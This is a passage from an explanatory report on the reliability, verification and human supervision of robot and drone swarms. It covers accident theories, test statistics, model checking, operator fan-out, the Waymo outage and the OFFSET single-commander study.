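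During that hour, more robots will fail. The model assumes that the swarm can escape only if at most a tenth of its robots are broken at once. The expected number of new failures during one escape grows with N², while the number the swarm can tolerate grows only with N. This is because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to escape. With the figures above, expected failures exceed the limit at a little over 30 robots. The modelled reliability is about 97 per cent with ten robots, 90 per cent with 20 and 50 per cent with 40.

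The experiments used ten robots, so the results for larger groups are extrapolations. The model also assumes that every breakdown is the worst type, in which a robot can't move but keeps signalling. If many robots died completely instead, a swarm of 40 would do better than the model predicts. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the trend is credible for this rule. Extra drones in the search example were spares, whereas each extra robot here may also break down and hold the others back. Millard (2016) likewise writes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that partly failed robots can cause problems that adding more robots doesn't solve.

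Making each robot more reliable would help more. In the model, if robots ran for an average of 24 hours before failing instead of eight, a swarm could have up to 70 robots, rather than 20, and still be 90 per cent reliable.

The robots could also deal with failed neighbours themselves. Bjerknes and Winfield mention a method, inspired by fireflies, in which robots flash in step, detect when another robot has failed and remove it. They compare what a large swarm needs to an immune system. A partly failed robot is harder to detect than a completely failed one because it still sends normal signals. For the e-pucks, a simpler fix might be for a robot to switch off its own lights when it detects that it isn't moving, which would make it a harmless obstacle.

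Another approach is to deal with faults before a robot breaks. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many faults develop gradually, so a swarm can detect a worn part early. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting after a failure. This approach wouldn't have helped in Orlando, where no parts were wearing out.

### Perrow and accidents that nobody can design out

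One robot's fault spread to the rest because the healthy e-pucks followed their rule correctly. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that some accidents can't be avoided because they come from interactions like these. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow classifies technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with *linear* interactions, such as an assembly line, parts affect one another in an order that people can see and expect. In a system with *complex* interactions, parts also affect one another in ways that the operators did not foresee and may not recognise at the time. A *tightly coupled* system has so little slack that a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A loosely coupled system gives people time to notice a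 problem and work around it.

According to Perrow, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* explains that no single part's failure accounts for them. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, calls the theory the more pessimistic of the two main views of safety in complex organisations.

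Perrow's theory is especially relevant to swarms because he thinks safeguards can make matters worse. Each backup adds parts and connections, which can create new types of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A backup can also hide a fault, because operators have less reason to look for one while the system keeps working. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applied Perrow's ideas to autonomous weapons in 2016.

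### The reply from high reliability theory

A research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. They concluded that good organisation can prevent the accidents Perrow considers inevitable. This view is called *high reliability theory*.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's requirements. Leaders must put safety first and say so consistently. People close to a problem need the authority to respond at once. The organisation must train continually, learn from near misses as well as accidents, and use simulation to imagine how things could fail. It also needs redundancy, with several independent channels for communicating and making decisions.

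Much of the apparent disagreement between the two theories about redundancy is about whether the backups are independent. For example, a geofence that rotates with a drone show isn't an independent check, because an error in the show's orientation rotates the geofence too. A second person who compares the show's coordinates with the actual launch site could catch that error.

The Orlando accident fits high reliability theory better than Perrow's, because an ordinary check could have caught the main error. As in Perrow's account, several small errors combined, and the crew had little spare time to deal with a fleet-wide restart shortly before the show. But the pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, told investigators that another five to ten minutes and another run through his checklist might have made the difference. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, independent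 verification of the settings and signed checklists.

Neither theory is easy to test. A plant that runs safely for forty years does not refute Perrow, who says only that an accident will happen eventually. After any accident, a supporter of high reliability theory can say that the organisation was not reliable enough. Both theories are more useful for finding weaknesses in a particular swarm than for predicting how often it will fail.

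Perrow's theory applies most clearly to swarms whose units react quickly to one another and whose operators can't see why. The Russian V2U drones are tightly coupled, because one drone's early attack can set off the others before anyone can intervene. Other swarms have much more slack. If one of the search drones drops out, the others may fill the gap minutes later, and the loss does no further damage.

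Local rules also limit complexity. In a swarm of 100 in which each unit reacts only to its six nearest neighbours, no unit has to deal with the other 93 directly. Similarly, Winfield and Nembrini point out that their robots broadcast by radio only their own identity and those of their immediate neighbours, so each has about as much to send in a swarm of 10,000 as in one of 100. Simple units with few rules are also easier to analyse fault by fault, and engineers can rehearse failures cheaply in simulation, as high reliability theory recommends.

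In the theory, local authority also belongs to trained people, who can recognise that something is wrong and do something that no procedure covers. Each robot in a swarm decides for itself, but only by following its local rule. The healthy e-puck was closer to the problem than anyone else, but its rule kept it circling its broken neighbour.

High reliability theory therefore applies mainly to the people who build and operate the swarm. Armed forces that want cheap units because they expect to lose them may find it hardest to learn from near misses. If a tenth of the drones do not return from an ordinary mission and nobody recovers the wreckage, the crew may never learn whether the cause was enemy fire, the wind or a software fault that every remaining drone shares.

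## What testing and proof can establish before a swarm is used

A crew that rarely recovers its lost drones learns little from missions, so it has to find as many faults as possible beforehand. It can do this with test flights or by calculating what the swarm will do.

### Why nobody can test every case

A team at the University of Bristol designed a robot swarm to run a cloakroom at public events. The robots drive under platforms that hold jackets and other belongings, lift the platforms and carry them to a delivery area. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes each robot's program as six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding an obstacle during each of these three.

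A tester can work through one robot's six states in an afternoon. Two such robots have 36 joint states, and ten have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, which would take almost two years to test at one per second. This count ignores where the robots are. If the floor has 100 squares, each robot has 600 combinations of state and square, and ten robots have about 6 × 10²⁷. Timing adds still more, and it matters because two drones can collide if they rely on old position reports.

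Many of the 60 million joint states are equivalent, because the robots are identical. If only the number of robots in each state matters, and not which robots they are, ten robots have 3,003 arrangements. A hundred robots have about 97 million, compared with a 78-digit number if each robot is tracked separately. This reduction makes some of the calculations below possible. It helps less in physical tests, where the robots' positions still matter.

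### What a run of successful tests shows

Since testers can't try everything, they try a sample. Suppose a swarm completes n missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n, because a swarm with a higher rate would get through n tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. The table uses the exact formula, since 3/n is too high when n is small.

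| Missions without a failure | Highest failure rate the tests leave open | Drone flights, if the swarm has 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

The same rule applies to a single machine, but each trial of a swarm needs the whole swarm, because some behaviour appears only in large groups. If the units are single-use attack drones at the Pentagon's target price of about $3,000 each, 3,000 realistic missions would destroy $900 million worth of them.

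Trials are also easy to overcount. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* reports a test of a collision check on eight drones outdoors. Twice a second, each drone calculates and broadcasts a box that should contain every place it could reach in the next four seconds. If its box overlaps another drone's, it brakes and hovers. The researchers ordered drones to the same point, and the check caught all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened.

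Even if the 140 attempts were independent, the check might still miss up to 2.1 per cent of such cases. But the team made only six flights with the full swarm, and drones in one flight share the same weather, software and radio conditions. For a fault that affects a whole flight, there were only six trials, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

The 3/n rule also covers only conditions like those in the tests, and changing the robots' local rule can make earlier trials irrelevant. It works best for a finished design in a stable setting, such as a warehouse, where ordinary work provides thousands of trials without separate testing.

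### Three ways to calculate what a swarm will do

Repeated simulation is the most common alternative to flying. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* combines a simulation of the individual units with statistics to estimate how likely an emergent behaviour is. The 3/n rule applies here too, but running 3,000 simulated missions takes only computing time. The Bristol team ran its simpler cloakroom simulation 1,000 times. As with the search drones, the resulting frequencies hold only for the simulated conditions.

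Engineers can also write equations for the average number of units in each state, as Lerman and Galstyan did for robots collecting objects. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10 per cent chance per second of finding something, an average of two will start picking something up in the next second. A computer can solve the equations for thousands of robots almost instantly, and they show which quantities matter most. The equations assume that a typical run is close to the average, which wasn't true of the simulated warehouse that sometimes jammed.

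*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability of an outcome instead of estimating it from a sample. A program lists every state that a model of the swarm can reach, with the probability of each step from one state to the next, and adds up the probabilities of all the routes to the outcome. For example, a robot that has a 10 per cent chance per second of finding food and gives up after 50 seconds will return without food with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of a hundred simulated trips would end this way, but model checking always includes the outcome because it covers every route.

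Exhaustive model checking works only if the model is small enough for a program to list all its states. For larger models, the program can follow random routes through the model and count the outcomes, a method called statistical model checking. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, used both methods on an ant-inspired algorithm for flying vehicles that search for a target. Both methods check only the model, so anything the modeller left out can still happen.

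### Model checking a swarm of foragers

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012), in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*, used a program called PRISM to apply the method to a swarm. Their earlier conference paper, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, shows how the method works on robots that search an arena for "food" and carry it to a nest. The robots use energy at every step and gain energy from each item of food, so the designer wants to know whether the swarm will gain more than it uses.

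Each robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, going home without any, or resting. The model checker PRISM could handle models with about ten billion states, but modelling each robot separately would soon exceed that. Konur and colleagues therefore modelled the whole swarm with one set of the five robot states and counted the robots in each. They used equations to calculate how many robots move between these states at each step, rounded to whole robots.

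They first simulated 100 robots with a fixed probability of finding food. The swarm lost energy when this probability was below 0.5 and gained energy when it was above. They then used PRISM to calculate the probability that the swarm's energy would never be below its starting level from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds. It was 0.59.

The 0.59 describes all the conditions analysed, which were swarms of 100 to 500 robots and every food probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It is not the chance that a particular swarm will succeed. Since the equations already replace the luck of individual robots with averages, the figure seems mostly to reflect how many of these food probabilities are favourable. An owner who knows that food is plentiful would have to limit the analysis to those conditions, and would get a different figure.

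Another result is more like a guarantee. In a version where food became steadily scarcer, PRISM verified that the energy of swarms with 100 to 500 robots started at 2 million units and never fell below 1.9 million. This bound applies to the model, and no number of simulation runs could have established it.

But the model leaves out collision avoidance, so it also misses the interference that can slow a large group of foraging robots. The guarantee is therefore least trustworthy for the largest swarms, where it would be most useful because they are the most expensive to test.

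The Bristol cloakroom model does include avoidance. Abeywickrama and colleagues found that the robots in their simpler simulation were more often avoiding something than doing their job. They warn that this could lead to *livelock*, in which robots keep moving but get nothing done, and they plan to add random time limits to the avoidance states.

### Proofs for any number of units

A result for swarms of 100 to 500 robots does not establish how a swarm of 501 will behave. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, presents a procedure that determines whether a swarm has a given emergent property when the number of robots has no upper limit. The procedure is *sound*, meaning its answers are correct, and *complete*, meaning it settles every case within its scope.

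At first sight this seems impossible, because there are infinitely many group sizes to check. A simplified example shows how one check can cover them all. Suppose that each drone is either searching or alarmed, and that a searching drone becomes alarmed one second after it hears any alarmed drone. Every drone hears every other, and alarmed drones stay alarmed. Instead of counting the drones in each state, we record only whether there are any. This leaves three patterns:

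1. All drones are searching.
2. Some are searching and some are alarmed.
3. All are alarmed.

The second pattern always leads to the third within one second, and the third never changes. Checking these three patterns therefore proves that one alarm always spreads to the whole swarm, whether it has ten drones or ten thousand.

Researchers call this kind of simplification *counter abstraction*. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio use it to replace a swarm of any size with an abstract model that can be much smaller. They tested their program on the alpha algorithm, an existing set of rules for robot swarms.

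The method works only if the units are identical and follow simple rules with a limited number of states. Otherwise, the list of patterns would never end. The three-pattern version also works only if the rule depends on whether a neighbour is alarmed, not on how many are. It would be useless for the robots that crowded at one charging station, because it discards the number their behaviour depends on. Position matters too, because if the drones could hear only nearby drones, a group that had drifted away might never hear the alarm.

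When units act with given probabilities, the question of whether a swarm has a property regardless of its size is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, offer a partial procedure and apply it to several examples from swarm robotics. The procedure can end without an answer, but it can still be useful because an engineer needs to verify only one particular swarm.

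A proof that holds for any number of units can also leave out a physical limit on that number. The small onboard computers would be fast enough to run the outdoor collision check for up to 3,968 drones, but according to *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, the radio network would become a problem long before that.

### From simulation to real robots

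Every calculation so far describes a simulation or a model, and real robots behave differently. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) describes this difference, known as the *reality gap*, as unavoidable and says it can make a swarm perform worse in reality than in simulation.

The Bristol team measured the gap with five robots in a mock cloakroom less than four metres square. The robots were supposed to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed into a buffer around it. The same control code ran in a detailed simulation and on the real robots, and each trial lasted 200 seconds.

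| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation, 10 trials | Real robots, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A robot is in front of the fire exit | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot is in the buffer | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot is in the buffer | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulation was too optimistic on all three measures. A simpler simulation was even more optimistic, placing a robot in front of the exit at only 14 of 200 sampled moments. The exact size of the gap between the simulated and physical results is uncertain because there were few trials, the robots moved partly at random, and the cameras tracking them lost between 10 and 21 per cent of the position data. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that running enough physical trials to determine the size of the gap would cost too much.

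The swarm still broke the rule about the fire exit in both simulations and with the real robots. A simulation can reveal a fault even if it is wrong about how often the fault occurs. The greater danger is that a simulation misses a fault, since a swarm that just meets a safety limit in simulation may exceed it on a real floor.

Swarms don't always perform worse in reality than in simulation. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports that a built-in protection system made real robots slow down and keep farther apart than in simulation. This improved their performance in a task that required a controlled speed, and made no significant difference in two tasks where the robots seldom met. The results suggest that errors in simulating individual robots matter more when the robots interact often, though the comparison covers only a few tasks.

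Few researchers test swarms outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying swarms. Only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiments, and only 1 per cent used more than three drones. The team's simulator delivered every message without delay, but outdoors each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. The researchers calculate that at least one of five messages in a row will arrive 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99). This assumes that the losses are independent, but a jammer that blocks one message will probably block the next four as well.

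### Putting the evidence together

Besides test results, regulators and buyers need an argument that links each danger to a requirement and each requirement to evidence. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *AERoS* that existing standards for industrial and service robots cover each robot individually but not the safety of a swarm as a whole. Their process, Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms, is meant to fill that gap.

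The process has six stages. Developers define what the swarm is for and what could go wrong, set measurable requirements to address those dangers, decide what data and test environments they need, design the local rules, verify the resulting behaviour, and test the swarm where people will use it. If a stage reveals a problem, they go back to an earlier one. Each stage also adds to a written safety case.

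The requirements apply to the swarm as a whole. In the cloakroom, for example, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. Developers must also set limits for a swarm with broken robots, which would force them to consider faults like the one in the half-broken robot that held back its neighbours.

Some of the example requirements would be nearly impossible to check. One allows less than one hard collision per day of faultless operation. Another allows such collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent when half the robots have motor faults. Even at a rate of one collision a day, detecting such a small increase would take thousands of years of operation. A simulator could shorten this, but its errors would probably be far larger than 0.1 per cent.

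Abeywickrama and colleagues left a full worked example of AERoS for future work. Part of one appears in their 2024 cloakroom study, in which they checked the same requirements with PRISM, two simulations and real robots, hoping each method would reveal errors in the others. Feedback from the engineers who did the checking led the designers to add a missing drop-off state to the simple simulation. But the team built the PRISM models from averaged simulation data, so the methods are not fully independent, and an error in the simulator would reappear in PRISM's results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists extending this kind of cross-checking beyond narrow tasks as an open problem for teams of humans and robots.

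Another approach is to prove less about the swarm and put a simple safeguard in each drone. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that separates the software that coordinates the swarm from the software that keeps a drone flying. Between them, a safety monitor on its own hardware enforces fixed rules. It also reports the drone's health so that the swarm can reassign the drone's task if necessary.

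According to their reliability model, such a design could have fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million flight hours if the monitor's coverage, the share of faults it handles correctly, is above 99.91 per cent. Nobody could confirm that failure rate by flight testing, because the 3/n rule would require 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous flight by one drone. Testing the coverage is more practical, because testers could introduce about 3,300 different faults and check whether the monitor handles them all. The safety argument then depends on how well those faults represent real ones.

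None of these methods has a public record of use on a swarm in regular service. The collision check comes closest, since it has run on research drones flying outdoors. AERoS and its successor have been tried on a laboratory cloakroom. The figure of one failure in ten million hours comes from a calculation. Armed forces may have better unpublished evidence, for example from the legal reviews that many states require for new weapons.

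### Is one machine easier to verify?

A single machine can be harder to verify than a swarm if a large neural network controls it. Such a network turns inputs into actions using millions or more numbers set during training, and engineers cannot read its rule as they can read "turn away within 20 metres". It also has far more possible inputs than a small swarm has joint states. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits, while the number of joint states for ten cloakroom robots on 100 squares has 28 digits.

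Most of those images would never occur, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference. It matters more whether engineers can group similar cases and check each group once. They can do this for identical robots with six states, which reduces 60 million joint states to 3,003 arrangements. It's much harder to know which images will produce the same response from a network, because a small change to an image may change the response.

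Some properties of neural networks can still be proved, because researchers have methods for calculating the range of outputs that a network can produce from a range of inputs. An engineer can also put a simple override around the network, such as the search drones' rule for turning back at the edge. That bound is then about as easy to prove for one neural-network drone as for ten drones with simple rules. Physical tests still take fewer flights for the single drone, because each trial needs only one.

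A swarm with simple fixed rules is easier to verify when the property being checked depends only on those rules or on the number of units in each state. It loses this advantage when the property depends on crowding, delays or the units' exact positions.

Many military swarms will have the added complexity of machine learning, because their drones will need neural networks to recognise targets. AERoS adapts an older process for assuring machine learning by treating emergence, rather than learning, as the main source of complexity. Its developers suggest also using the older process if the robots learn. Verifying such a swarm means checking what could go wrong with one drone and what happens when a hundred of them react to one another's mistakes.

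## What one person can see, direct and stop

Testing will not find every fault, so the owner of a swarm usually also wants a person watching it who can step in. This is easy to arrange for a single machine. Whether one person can supervise a hundred depends largely on how often the machines need help and whether they need it at the same time.

### How many separate machines one person can handle

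Suppose a robot can work for five minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes 30 seconds. While that robot works alone, its operator has time to help ten others, so one person can keep 11 robots going. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a general formula for this number, which they call *fan-out*:

fan-out = NT ÷ IE + 1

NT is the *neglect time*, how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IE is the *interaction effort*, here the time one intervention takes. In the example, the fan-out is 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11. A robot steered by joystick has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

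Doubling the neglect time or halving the length of each intervention would raise the fan-out from 11 to 21. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two are linked. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for longer, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator gains nothing. A designer can also inflate the fan-out by slowing the robot down. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it needs help less often but gets less done. Adding robots makes each intervention longer, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

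The operator's trust also affects how many robots they can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can actually manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who doesn't trust the robot in the example and checks it every two minutes can handle only five robots (120 ÷ 30 + 1). One who trusts it to run alone for ten minutes will often find it stuck. In the paper's user study, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

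The figure of 11 also holds only if the robots need help in turn, at even intervals. If all 11 need it at once, the average wait is two and a half minutes and the last robot waits five. If working times and intervention times both vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, as in the simplest queueing models), a robot waits about a minute on average, even though the operator is idle for about a sixth of the time. With six robots the average wait falls to about 20 seconds, so a cautious owner would give each operator well under 11 robots.

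### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The late answers added to the congestion.

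Waymo's account is good evidence that there was a backlog of requests, since the company had no obvious reason to invent one that made it look bad, but it is weaker evidence of how much the backlog mattered. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, an explanation that is plausible but also in the company's interest. It doesn't say how many requests came in, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited.

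A robotaxi fleet is not a swarm, because each car has its own passengers and route, and none takes over another's job. The cars needed help at the same time because the same event affected all of them. A jammer could also make a hundred drones need help at once, and in a swarm the units would also react to neighbours that had stopped.

Waymo had introduced the checks early on, out of caution, and says they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should lengthen the neglect time and shorten the queue, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake in the unusual conditions the checks were meant for.

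### One order for the whole group

At 11 machines per person, a hundred separate machines need ten operators. A swarm can need far fewer, because an order such as "search the field" takes 30 seconds to give whether it goes to ten units or a hundred. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that direct control of individual units in a swarm is "both impossible and counterproductive", and that human involvement must shift towards the swarm as a whole. "Impossible" is too strong for a swarm of three, but direct control can be counterproductive because an operator who moves one unit out of place also changes what its neighbours do.

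A display that summarises the swarm shows the operator less of what individual drones are doing. Suppose the screen shows the swarm as one symbol at its average position. If 50 drones pass a hospital 100 metres to the left and 50 pass it 100 metres to the right, the symbol crosses the hospital roof even though no drone does. An average battery level can also look healthy while ten drones are about to come down.

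Operators therefore often still need to look at single robots, for example to diagnose a fault (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*). *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in an underground robotics contest that allowed each team one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at its first event the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or locations. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface. *GURU* (2026) describes a tool for supervising aircraft teams that lets an operator open any one agent and see its goal, the messages it has received and its predicted path. To benefit from such a tool, an operator supervising a hundred agents has to know which one to open.

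Hunt and colleagues tested how well people keep track of a swarm when its size changes. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying as a flock. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to say which of four colours it had been and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw clips with 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw clips with 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

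People tended to rate a clip with a given number of drones as harder if the previous clip had slightly more drones than if it had the same number. The researchers call this "workload residue". It suggests that an operator whose swarm is slowly losing units may not feel much relief. The effect disappeared after jumps of eight or more drones, but people became less accurate when the number jumped up. The effects were small, and the task involved only watching. The researchers note that real software could report a missing drone automatically.

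### Goals, settings, leaders and boundaries

Designers largely decide before launch how a swarm distributes tasks and coordinates its units. The person on duty then controls the swarm mostly by giving orders, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat as a separate means of control. These orders can take several forms.

The operator can set a goal, such as searching a particular building, and let the software determine which units go and how. This takes the least work but gives the operator little control over how the swarm carries out the task.

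Changing a setting in the local rule, such as the distance between units, gives an operator more influence over how the swarm moves, but the effect can be hard to judge. In the Bordeaux flights, strengthening alignment had little effect until the drones neared a threshold, where the whole group changed its behaviour.

The operator can also steer one unit and let the others follow it, but an enemy who captures that leader can steer them too. If the units average their headings and each hears all the others, a leader with a fixed heading gradually turns the rest towards it, just as the false robot pulled down the radiation estimate. One leader among 100 units needs about 69 rounds of averaging to close half the gap between the others' heading and its own, while ten leaders need seven.

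Finally, the operator can set a boundary and let the units operate freely inside it. This works even if the operator doesn't understand what the swarm is doing, so boundaries are useful when the other means fail. But a boundary can't make the swarm do anything in particular.

### When a correct order comes too early

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. But a swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while, because its units need time to respond to one another after each order. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues call this *neglect benevolence* in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). Even a correct order can make things worse if it arrives before the swarm has settled.

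In one study, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide that contained 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on "constraints" that made robots less than 1.5 metres apart move away from each other and robots more than 3 metres apart move closer.

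Each robot misread the ordered heading by a random angle. To correct for this, every two seconds it replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. If robots typically misread an order by 60 degrees, the average of all 40 is off by only about 10 degrees (60 ÷ √40), but the group needs several rounds to reach that average. Each new order brings new errors, and the averaging has to start again.

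Switching on the constraints too early also causes trouble. The robots had to infer their neighbours' headings from how those neighbours moved. With the constraints on, a robot might be moving west only to make room for another, and its neighbours would mistake west for its heading.

Each operator did the task under three conditions. In two of them, information took ten seconds to travel each way, so operators saw the result of an order 20 seconds after giving it. In one of these two, the screen also showed a prediction of where each robot would be when an order took effect.

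| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Headings ordered | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to one another, and a value of zero means the swarm has split. With the delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected, as neglect benevolence predicts. But they did worse at their actual task, which was finding targets.

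The timing of the constraints is more direct evidence. When people used them after most of their orders, the swarm's heading ended up further from the one they wanted. Those who used them least got the robots to agree on a heading after 74 per cent of their orders, but covered less ground. The two groups found about the same number of targets. Participants chose their own timing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a single early order.

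Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, later proved that the effect exists in simple swarms, specifically a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), people learned to come close to the best timing, and did better with displays that showed how close the units were to agreement. In an emergency, though, an operator may not have time to wait, and repeatedly correcting a swarm that seems to be going wrong may keep it from settling.

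### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET, the American programme that gave operators a playbook of swarm tactics. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" to the question in its title.

The study covered one team at the programme's final exercise, held at an army training site in Kentucky in November 2021. A commander in a virtual reality headset directed small drones and ground robots as they searched a mock town for tags that stood for enemies, bombs and civilians. Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years.

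Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were above the overload threshold. That is about 3 per cent, or 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The commanders rated their own workload lower still, at an average of 33 out of 100.

These figures have several weaknesses. The team couldn't measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job, because no eye tracker fitted under the headset. The team used an average from a model of a different task instead. The noise meter broke down on every shift. Stress, however, seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort for a commander who was barely moving, so some of the recorded overload may be false. About a sixth of the estimates come from a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room and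 used only simulated vehicles.

The average also does not show when the overload happened. On 16 November visitors came to watch, and the commander sent out 74 of the 91 real vehicles within 35 minutes. During that time 16 per cent of the estimates indicated overload. The longest period of continuous overload came shortly afterwards and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to cover more than two kilometres. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries at the time, not giving a difficult order.

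A count of "100 robots" can include simulated vehicles, and it can be a total over time rather than the number deployed at once. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated, over the rest of the shift. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the team had more than a hundred deployed simultaneously during the exercise.

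The next day, the equipment failed before the commander reached the limit of their attention. The radio network needed repeated restarts during the first hour and a half of a two-hour shift, and every vehicle had to be restarted each time. The commander's interface also crashed. Gusts reached 45 kilometres per hour, stronger than any the team had flown in before.

### What the commander did not have to decide

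A person who spends 30 seconds on each intervention could handle 100 separate machines only if each ran for 49.5 minutes without help, according to the fan-out formula, but the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The commander could manage that many drones because software and other people made most of the decisions.

A central computer, the dispatcher, usually chose which vehicles to send, based on their equipment and how close they were. Each vehicle planned its own route and tried to resolve blockages by itself. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home. The group was therefore somewhere between a swarm and a fleet, and probably easier to follow than a swarm with no central computer.

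Much of the planning happened before the mission. Adams says that preparing a new play raised a commander's workload, but launching a finished plan hardly changed it. Other people changed the batteries, watched for danger in the field and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. Another OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work into five roles. Its commander followed the situation without directing the swarm, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and the individual robots.

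In OFFSET, the vehicles recognised an enemy by reading a printed tag and looking up its number, so nobody had to decide from a blurred picture whether a figure was a soldier or a farmer. OFFSET therefore shows that one well-trained person, with a crew and good software, can keep a hundred vehicles busy, but not that this person could judge a hundred possible attacks, which is closer to what diplomats mean by meaningful human control. If each judgement took 30 seconds, all hundred would take 50 minutes.

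### Stopping a swarm

The OFFSET commander could order a single vehicle to stop or return, or choose a whole tactic from a list and end it. But the vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the radio mast and sometimes lost contact, so an order might not reach them.

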